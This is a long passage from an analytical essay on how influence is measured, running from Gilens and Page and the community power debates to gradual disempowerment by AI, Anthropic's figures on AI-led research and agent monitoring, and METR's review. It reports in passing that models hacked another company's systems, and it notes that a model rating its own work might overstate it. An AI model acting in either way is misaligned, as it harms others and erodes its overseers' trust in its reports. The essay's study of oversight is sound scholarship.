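where F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for opponents. Logarithms make each additional group matter less. Going from one supporter to two adds about 0.41 to the score, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.09.

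Each of the three influences predicts policy when tested alone. The results change when all three are in the same model:

| Coefficient on policy change | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups held constant, a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance rose from about 18 per cent when one affluent person in five was in favour to about 45 per cent when four in five were. The positions of interest groups were almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted, with a correlation of 0.04. Gilens and Page found that business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them were active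 on a typical issue. They concluded that the evidence favoured theories of economic-elite domination and biased pluralism.

The results are less stark than this conclusion suggests. All three influences together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The standard error on the figure for average citizens was 0.08, so even if the model is right, their true effect could plausibly be as high as about 0.19, which is still far below the figure for the affluent.

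The "economic elites" were also very different from Mills's heads of corporations and the military, or from Hunter's forty leaders. Many households at the ninetieth percentile of income consist of two people with good professional jobs. Gilens and Page defended using this group as a proxy for elites by citing a 2011 survey in which the opinions of the top 2 per cent of earners were closer to those of the top tenth than to those of the average respondent. That comparison used 13 questions and only 76 people in the top group. They inferred that the truly wealthy have even more influence than their estimates suggest, which is reasonable if the opinions of the wealthy resemble those of the affluent but are more extreme.

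In the terms of the earlier debate, Gilens and Page thought their work was mainly about the first face of power, who wins on contested issues, and partly about the second, because many of the proposals in the surveys never got serious attention in Washington. But they could not distinguish proposals that officials rejected from proposals that officials refused to consider. They also remarked that some earlier scholars had tried to show that lobbies have no influence, particularly during the Cold War, "when unflattering depictions of U.S. politics may have been thought unpatriotic". They were right to say "may", because they offered no evidence for this motive.

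### The oligarchy headlines and the replies

When the article began to circulate in April 2014, BBC News ran the headline "Study: US is an oligarchy, not a democracy". Gilens and Page had used the word "oligarchy" only when describing another scholar's theory. They concluded that if a small number of affluent people and business organisations dominate policy, America's claim to be a democratic society is "seriously threatened". The word was still in public use in January 2025, when President Joe Biden warned in his farewell address that an oligarchy was taking shape in America, though he was speaking of extreme wealth, far above the ninetieth percentile.

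Several political scientists reanalysed the data or challenged the interpretation. In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and of the affluent agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. That is roughly 98 cases to 87, so the middle would have been ahead if six had gone the other way.

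Omar Bashir (2015) objected to the statistical model. The opinions of the two income groups had a correlation of 0.78, so the model had to separate their effects using the fairly small differences between them. Bashir argued that this made it prone to underestimate the middle group's influence by a wide margin. Peter Enns (2015) argued that because the groups mostly want the same things, a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle group much of what it wanted.

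Gilens and Page had anticipated Enns's point. They acknowledged that average citizens often get the policies they favour, but called this "democracy by coincidence" because it would stop as soon as the affluent changed their minds. Gilens repeated the argument in a published response to Enns. Gilens and Page were measuring influence, while Branham and his colleagues were counting wins, and a group can win without having influence. If 52 per cent of middle-income people and 90 per cent of the affluent favour a tax cut that Congress passes, a count of majorities shows only that both groups got what they wanted. Gilens and Page's model also uses the 38-point gap in their support.

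Counting wins can also exaggerate a group's influence, because most proposals fail and a group that usually opposes change will often win without doing anything. The American system makes change so difficult that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. But Gilens and Page's conclusion depends on a model that must separate two closely related sets of opinions, and Bashir's criticism of it is serious. The affluent probably have more influence than the middle, but the evidence is too weak to show that the middle has almost none.

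The large sample removed one weakness of the community studies, whose results could depend on whether the researchers had looked at redevelopment or at the schools. But polling organisations had selected the issues, and they ask about matters that already get attention. Gilens and Page acknowledged that their data underrepresented narrow measures such as a tax break for one or two firms, where a lobby may face no opposition. An issue that neither politicians nor pollsters raised could not enter the data, so part of Bachrach and Baratz's objection to Dahl also applies to Gilens and Page.

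The dispute also moved to new questions about measurement: who counts as the elite, whether to count majorities or degrees of support, and whether getting what one wants is the same as having influence. The last question is Dahl's old problem of a city in which leaders and voters agree. The 1,779 cases helped with it less than one might expect, because the two income groups were on opposite sides in only 185 of them. But the critics could work from the same figures within a few years of publication, and readers can see which choice produces which result. In the dispute over New Haven, the two sides never agreed on which cases to count.

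## How is human influence being measured as AI spreads, and who has a stake in the result?

Hunter and Dahl asked which people had influence over a city, and Gilens and Page asked the same about the United States. Some AI researchers now ask whether people in general could lose influence as organisations hand over work and decisions to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen step by step in the economy, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power, and proposes ways to measure the loss.

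### How people might lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but these systems have also needed people in order to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

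If AI systems did most of the work and staffed most of the offices, governments would need their citizens less. The closest existing case cited is the "rentier state", whose government is funded by oil revenue or similar income and can give less attention to its people.

Nobody has to plan such a change. A company that lets software choose its suppliers may undercut one that waits for a manager to decide, so the slower company follows. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. If people lose their wages and live on state payments, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

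In the milder version of the hypothesis, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. Economic growth could still look strong, so Kulveit and colleagues want separate measures of influence. In the worst version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that governments look after people mainly because they need their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections have so far had the backing of a population whose labour and obedience the government needed. There is no evidence yet to settle this, because no government has been able to do without both labour and obedience.

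### The proposed indicators

| Area | Some of the proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share as a separate category; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI systems |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
| Government | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

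Labour's share of GDP already has a long record. In the United States it has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. Most of the other indicators would need new data, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people.

Counting corporate decisions would raise the same problem as counting political decisions did in New Haven. Suppose an AI system draws up three options for a factory, all of which involve closing it, and the board votes for one. A researcher who counts votes would record a human decision, but Bachrach and Baratz would also have asked who drew up the options.

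Software's unsupervised spending is easier to count but harder to interpret, because a company that lets software reorder printer paper may score higher than one that lets it recommend whom to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues treat the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. But laws also grow longer when lobbyists win exemptions, and an AI system that explains bills clearly could make a complicated law easier to follow. The dispute over Gilens and Page's results suggests that it is also hard to measure how well democratic mechanisms work.

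Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people do what they want or displacing their influence. An accountant who uses AI to check a tax return may have gained influence over her work or lost it, depending on whether she can still overrule the software.

### What happens in conversations with Claude?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured something narrower. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

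They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not true to his own values, or his actions go against those values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a comment that misstates his view. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. Severe cases include an AI confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against him, and a user relying on an AI for all his moral judgements.

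The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since always answering "mild" would meet it except on severe cases. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

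Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018 per cent. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never come back to say so.

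Rates differed widely between subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. The overall rate could therefore rise simply because more people asked about relationships.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in the users who leave ratings.

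Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Asking people whether they are satisfied would therefore miss some of the effect, a problem Lukes warned about when others have shaped what people want.

The study measured effects on individuals who used one company's product for one week. It could have found no distortion while employers replaced most of their staff with AI, or a great deal of distortion in a country where people still made every public decision. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish these individual effects from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, describing that loss as more permanent and structural.

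### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

Companies have also published indices of how much work people delegate to AI. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, against about 50 per cent on its consumer site. These figures give some idea of delegation in the economy, but they cover only Claude's customers, and a delegated task does not necessarily involve a major decision.

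A year later Anthropic published an index of its own research, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In it, the company reported how much of the work AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kulveit and colleagues had asked for indicators on narrower systems such as research. AI research matters especially, because people who lost influence over it would have less say in what later AI systems can do.

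The index borrows its scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

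Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records, including workplace messages. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

A model might overstate its own contribution or read enthusiastic messages from staff too literally. But even a perfect rating would show who did the work, not who had influence over it. For example, Mayor Lee left it to Edward Logue to draw the boundaries of the Church Street project, but few people would conclude that Lee had lost control of redevelopment.

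The figures on oversight bear more directly on human influence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of what models can do may not show how much work companies automate, or whether people can still oversee it. Anthropic reported that in August about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

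People therefore reviewed about one flagged transcript in 2,000. This could mean that the filters work well and save human attention for serious cases, or that people see very little of what happens. The low rate of blocking is equally ambiguous, like the silence of New Haven's Citizens Action Commission.

### An outside check

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal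 model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

The two figures need not conflict, because an engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But there are reasons to distrust the higher one. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compared a staff figure of 4 for an earlier model with a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for the speed-up in labour. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

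The test scores also depend on choices. METR used Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch AI had created. Todd had found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the two versions gave different results, but he could not get a clear explanation. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contained more coding tasks and Epoch's depended more on advanced mathematics.

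The result also depends on which models are measured. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, thezvi noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and outsiders knew about them only because Anthropic had let METR see the data. thezvi also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts against any suspicion that its expectations biased the findings.

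### Who gains from a high or a low reading?

Anthropic has reasons to want AI's measured share of work to be high. On 4 June 2026 it cited its own data, including Claude's share of more than 80 per cent of code contributions, to argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (Quartz, 2026). A few days earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and an investor could read the 80 per cent figure as evidence of a very good product. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026).

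High readings also support the policies Anthropic favours. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the company published the same month, argued that AI was accelerating too fast for transparency alone to be enough and that governments needed a larger role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised substantial financial backing for the company's legislative proposals.

But a high estimate can also hurt Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's report that the company had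 already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The estimate of 1.9 is just under two and its range extends well above two, so a small change in method could determine whether the threshold is met. Anthropic would also lose sales if governments acted on its call for a slowdown. Readers therefore cannot infer from Anthropic's interests alone whether its figures might be too high or too low.

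Opponents of regulation gain from a low estimate of AI's influence. Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and an industry slowdown on 12 September 2026. Five days later, Anthropic released its index and linked it to the debate on slowing down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Altman wanted a slower pace, so a person could accept a high estimate and still oppose regulation.

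Opponents also have a case that does not depend on their interests. Amodei himself had written in June that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and that regulators often lack the information they need. A law that relied on a company's rating of its own work would have the second problem. OpenAI had objected to something different on 3 June, a day before Anthropic's post. It held that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

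Governments can gain from either reassuring or alarming figures. Figures that look harmless help an administration that wants companies to police themselves, as Trump's does, and a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. A government that wants more power over AI companies can cite alarming figures to demand it. The hypothesis has also entered debates about military policy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists gradual disempowerment among the problems that arms control should address. Fujimoto and Benz work at an American national laboratory but write in their own name.

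### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that the process would run so smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main cause of change and depict a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites C. Wright Mills's 1959 criticism of theories that describe society as a system and leave out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse course, possibly before the technology is very advanced.

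Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems, and several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. But these were reactions to security risks, and none gave ordinary people more influence.

Jedlička also somewhat overstates his case. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and co-ordinate, and they argue that attempts to protect influence in one area can weaken it in another, for example when state payments make people dependent on the state. They show that this could happen, but not that it usually would.

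He also argues that indices can help to create what they describe, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. If Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research, rivals may hurry to delegate as much of theirs to AI, or voters may demand limits, and either response would change the next measurement.

### How far does the comparison with community power go?

Nobody can observe influence directly, in a city or in a society that uses AI, so researchers have to choose a proxy, and different proxies can give very different answers about the same place. Anthropic's staff, like Hunter's informants in Atlanta, reported what well-placed people believed, while the test scores gave a much smaller figure. In both cases readers also tend to generalize from a local result to a whole system, although one company's research department does not represent society, just as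 New Haven did not represent the United States.

But AI systems are not a social class. A researcher could list Hunter's businessmen and ask what they wanted, and Dahl's test for a ruling elite requires a group with its own preferences. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis does not require AI systems to want anything, so it might be true even if a researcher found no ruling group. Workers may also lose influence to the owners of AI companies rather than to AI. A fall in labour's share of GDP would look the same in both cases, but if the owners gained the influence, the old question of which people govern would still apply.

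Dahl mainly wanted to know who governed New Haven in the 1950s, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to know whether human influence is falling and whether people could recover it. Some errors matter less when measuring a trend. If Claude always gave itself slightly too much credit, the rise between February and August would still be real. But a different rating model, or a change in how staff record their work, could produce a rise by itself.

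The biggest practical difference is that AI companies hold much of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that information on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations, so another company could repeat the study on its own users, but outsiders cannot recheck the original conversations.

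METR could disclose that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", but not what most of that evidence was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. His argument is reasonable, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Dahl gave Domhoff his interview transcripts, which Domhoff could quote against him, but METR's critics have no such access.

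## How can contested measurements of human influence stay useful?

People who measure AI's effect on human influence could easily repeat the mistakes of the community power researchers, who never agreed on what would settle their dispute and eventually lost interest in it. The debate suggests several precautions, but we need to check whether each would have helped in Atlanta or New Haven and whether it has worked for anyone who tried it. Most of the evidence on whether they have worked comes from disputes about other subjects, mainly immigration and the decline of democracy.

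### Say beforehand what would count against each conclusion

In the New Haven dispute, missing evidence favored the pluralists under Dahl's test, but it also favored those of his critics who interpreted a lack of open conflict as a sign of control.

The two sides could have agreed in 1957 on what would count against each of them. If Mayor Lee had pushed through a large project despite open opposition from the First New Haven National Bank, that would have counted against business control. If his staff had repeatedly dropped plans because they expected the bank to object, that would have counted against the pluralists. With neither kind of evidence, the two sides would have had to conclude that they could not tell who was right. They probably would have reached that conclusion, since Lee, as far as anyone knows, never openly refused the bank anything it badly wanted. But the agreement would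 have given researchers a reason to look for abandoned plans while Lee's staff still remembered them.

It would not have bound everyone, since a critic who thinks a real elite is indifferent to the outcome of particular decisions cannot name a decision that would change his mind.

Psychologists have tried something similar in "adversarial collaborations", in which opponents design a test together, often with a neutral colleague as referee. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator and traced most of the disagreement to the instructions in their earlier studies. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had only stated the goal.

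In 2023 Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, with Barbara Mellers as referee, re-examined their conflicting findings on money and happiness. Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, and Killingsworth that it keeps rising. They found that both were partly right, because happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among the unhappiest fifth or so.

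A larger collaboration on consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, was less conclusive. Supporters of two rival theories agreed on predictions in advance, and a separate group tested the predictions on 256 people. The results contradicted parts of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

These collaborations worked best when the opponents disagreed about something they could observe and the disagreement came from a difference in method. Nobody tried one on New Haven, and these well-known cases may be more successful than average.

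### Publish the answer under several definitions

Dahl defined New Haven's upper class by a debutante ball. If he had also defined it by club membership and published both results in 1961, readers would have seen how much the results depended on the definition, though the comparison would not have shown them who ran the city.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* that a single published figure can hide many such choices. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test the politically charged claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a striking result.

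The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

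The organisers identified 107 choices that several teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The teams could change their models after seeing one another's results, but none did. Such variation also occurs outside political subjects. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that 70 teams testing nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans also reached different results, and no two prepared the data in the same way.

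In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by net arrivals in a year, and the survey asked separately about jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration might reduce support for housing programmes but leave support for pensions unchanged. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had reproduced a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

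Both points favour publishing several definitions. If the teams' results differed partly because the teams answered different questions, someone who read only one team's paper would not know which question it had answered. But publishing all the results would not have produced agreement, because researchers also interpreted similar sets of results differently. The share of a team's estimates that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

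### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Reviewers of the community power studies could not test whether researchers' political views had driven the findings, because hardly anyone had recorded those views. Before the analysis, Breznau and colleagues asked the participating researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and later found no significant link between the answers and the results.

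Breznau then reopened the question with the economist George Borjas in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau 2026). They argued that the earlier analysis had held the teams' design choices constant, although politics might affect the findings through those choices. Reviewers of the community studies could have made the same mistake. If training leads sociologists to ask about reputations, and a reviewer compares only studies that asked about reputations, training will seem to make no difference to the findings.

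They classified 31 of the 71 teams with numerical results as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. Without adjustments, the average estimates differed little, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. When they adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031), roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Researchers who rated the models without knowing which teams had produced them gave the moderate teams' models the highest ratings.

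Borjas and Breznau acknowledged that nine teams were too few for a firm conclusion and that the experiment was not designed to test for ideology. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but argued that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 estimates by four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Stats and Society blog post that sides with them, each of these teams was the only one in its discipline category. The model compared teams within a category, so it had nothing to compare these four with. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect was no longer significant.

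Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that the criticism required no correction.

Both sides had also tried many models. Borjas and Breznau, using a lenient threshold, found a significant effect in 88 per cent of 883 combinations, while Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant effect in 3 of 84. Publishing results under several definitions therefore has a weakness, because somebody has to choose which ones to include. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) had already made this point in *Reply to Auspurg*, writing that what counts as a justified model "is itself heavily contested".

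The evidence for an effect of ideology is weak because it depends on how one classifies a few teams. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, the data cannot rule out an effect, so the question remains open for now.

### Use several methods and report where they disagree

Researchers might have avoided some of the dispute over New Haven by reporting results from two methods side by side. Dahl based his book on decisions in which the mayor took the initiative. If he had also included the lawyer Harold Grabino's remark about the power of the bank, readers could have asked why the two kinds of evidence conflicted.

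In a recent dispute about democracy, researchers did compare methods in public. Many scholars believe, largely because of indices such as V-Dem's, that democracy is declining around the world. V-Dem, a research project, usually has five to ten experts rate each aspect of a country's politics. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng compared these ratings with facts that take little judgement to record. They found that ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed for their work.

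Little and Meng offered two explanations for the difference. Experts might have become stricter because the news was full of stories about democratic decline, or leaders might have turned to subtler methods that the facts Little and Meng had collected would miss. They thought stricter experts explained at least part of the difference. Expert ratings of whether an election was "free and fair" had a typical spread of 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, which is enough disagreement to make this plausible.

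Little and Meng's position was close to Dahl's, since they trusted observable outcomes over informed opinion. Their critics resembled Bachrach and Baratz in arguing that such outcomes can miss important changes, since a government that quietly weakens the courts may leave election results unchanged for years. Little and Meng had a good answer. Leaders usually undermine rivals to win elections, so those who succeed should be staying in power longer. But they also put the burden of proof on those who claimed a decline. As in New Haven, this makes "no change" the default conclusion when the evidence is poor.

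Their critics replied in the same issue of the journal. Gorokhovskaia's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) disputed the suggestion that alarm in the American media had influenced the experts at Freedom House, where she works. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers argued in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that apparently objective measures also involve a good deal of judgement. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), using observable facts to predict the experts' scores. They reported a decline that began later and was smaller than some of the indices had shown.

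Little and Meng closed the exchange with *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, one party's summary of the debate. They reported that none of the replies disputed their finding that electoral competition had held steady over the past decade. When they put the indices on a common scale, the differences were modest. Several tests had found no bias among experts, but these tests did not cover changes in experts' standards over time. The remaining disputes were over which countries to study, how broadly to define democracy, how far to rely on experts, and how strong the evidence for a decline must be.

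The community power researchers needed decades to reach about this point. The exchange on democracy went faster because both sides used public data and answered each other in the same journal, and because they learned what to look for next by comparing methods. They could collect more facts about courts and civil liberties, or ask experts more specific questions. The comparison did not show which method was right. A guide published by Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends choosing the method to suit the question, since expert judgements are more open to bias and objective measures may miss things that are hard to count.

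### Do not read a whole society from one place

Dahl's readers treated New Haven as representative of the United States, and the dispute over democratic backsliding shows how little one place can reveal about a total. Little and Meng calculated that if experts had wrongly rated ten countries as declining, each by a fifth of the scale, correcting those ratings would change the average across the world's roughly 200 countries by only one-hundredth of the scale.

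Ten countries could each lose a fifth of their democracy scores while the global average barely moved, so a steady average should not reassure the people who live in them. V-Dem's reports often weight countries by population to describe the average person's experience. This gives a gloomier picture than counting each country once, and it lets large countries dominate the result. Both figures are correct, and a careful report would print both and name the countries that account for the difference.

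Readers of *Who Governs?* would have benefited most from a caution against generalizing beyond the place studied. Dahl's findings about New Haven would have stood, but readers would have had less reason to apply them to Atlanta, let alone Congress.

### Keep the measurement apart from the verdict

In 1966, Walker and Dahl argued about whether describing low turnout also meant approving of it. Part of the trouble was that the pluralists' key words could both describe and praise. "Pluralist" described a distribution of influence, but many readers also took it as praise. If Dahl had reported in one chapter how few citizens took part and discussed in another whether a democracy should accept this, Walker would still have disagreed with the second chapter, but he would have had less reason to distrust the first.

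The immigration study shows how people can read a value judgement into an estimate without noticing. Borjas and Breznau treated public support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so a positive estimate looked like good news about immigration. A commenter on the Stats and Society post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for these programmes. A researcher with that view would be pro-immigration and hope for a negative estimate.

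The best reason to separate measurement from judgement is that people who reject the judgement can still use the measurement. There is no good evidence that the separation makes readers more trusting. Little and Meng kept the two mostly apart and still described some of their opponents' claims as "alarmist".

### Give opponents the records, and keep measuring

Dahl's sharing of his interview transcripts was the most useful thing either side did for the other. In one interview, the redevelopment official Ralph Taylor told Dahl that the city had pressured Senator Prescott Bush to get federal approval for Church Street. Dahl replied that he did not really understand why Bush had been helpful and should have asked Edward Logue. Domhoff followed this up because it suited his theory, and concluded that researchers can seldom reconstruct decisions reliably until the archives open. Lee's and Logue's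 papers, which contain many letters to and from Bush, became available at Yale only in the 1990s.

Opponents are also more likely to find mistakes. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment in which applicants for research jobs did a coding task containing a simple error, which gave some of them a result they expected and others a surprising one. Those who got the surprising result were 20 per cent more likely to find the error. Opponents of a finding are in much the same position, since they did not expect the published result. Auspurg and Brüderl could identify the four excluded teams because Breznau and colleagues had put the anonymised data and code online. Open records did not make the two sides agree, but they narrowed the argument to how to classify those teams.

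Records are more useful if they form a series. Most community power researchers studied a town once, so when publishing on the subject collapsed in the 1980s, as Peng's counts show, nobody had a series to continue. By contrast, the survey that Breznau and colleagues used included questions about the role of government in five waves between 1985 and 2016, and researchers have used the wider survey programme in more than 10,000 publications. Regular surveys of New Haven from 1950 to 1980 would not have settled whether the mayor or the bank had more power, but they would have shown whether the strong mayor's office of the 1950s was typical.

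Little and Meng's findings give another reason to keep measuring when few scholars are interested. Attempts by leaders to get round term limits were most common in 2006, before most scholars were paying attention to backsliding, so a project that started when the subject became popular would have missed the peak. Money can still run out, though, and Polity, one of the three indices that scholars of backsliding have mainly used, stops in 2018.

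### A worked example: corporate decisions made by AI

One indicator that Kulveit and colleagues proposed is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Suppose a research group wants to measure this fraction in a way that both believers in gradual disempowerment and sceptics could use.

The group first has to define its terms. It might count as major any decision that closes a site, dismisses more than fifty people or commits more than 1 per cent of a year's revenue. "Mainly made by AI" could mean that no person approved the decision, that software drew up the options, or that people chose what the software recommended. Imagine a firm that made 200 major decisions in a year:

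| Definition of a decision mainly made by AI | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person approved it | 10 | 5% |
| Software drew up the options | 120 | 60% |
| People chose what software recommended | 144 | 72% |

These figures are invented, but a real firm could easily produce a similar spread. If the group published only the first row, sceptics would quote it for years, and believers would do the same if it published only the last.

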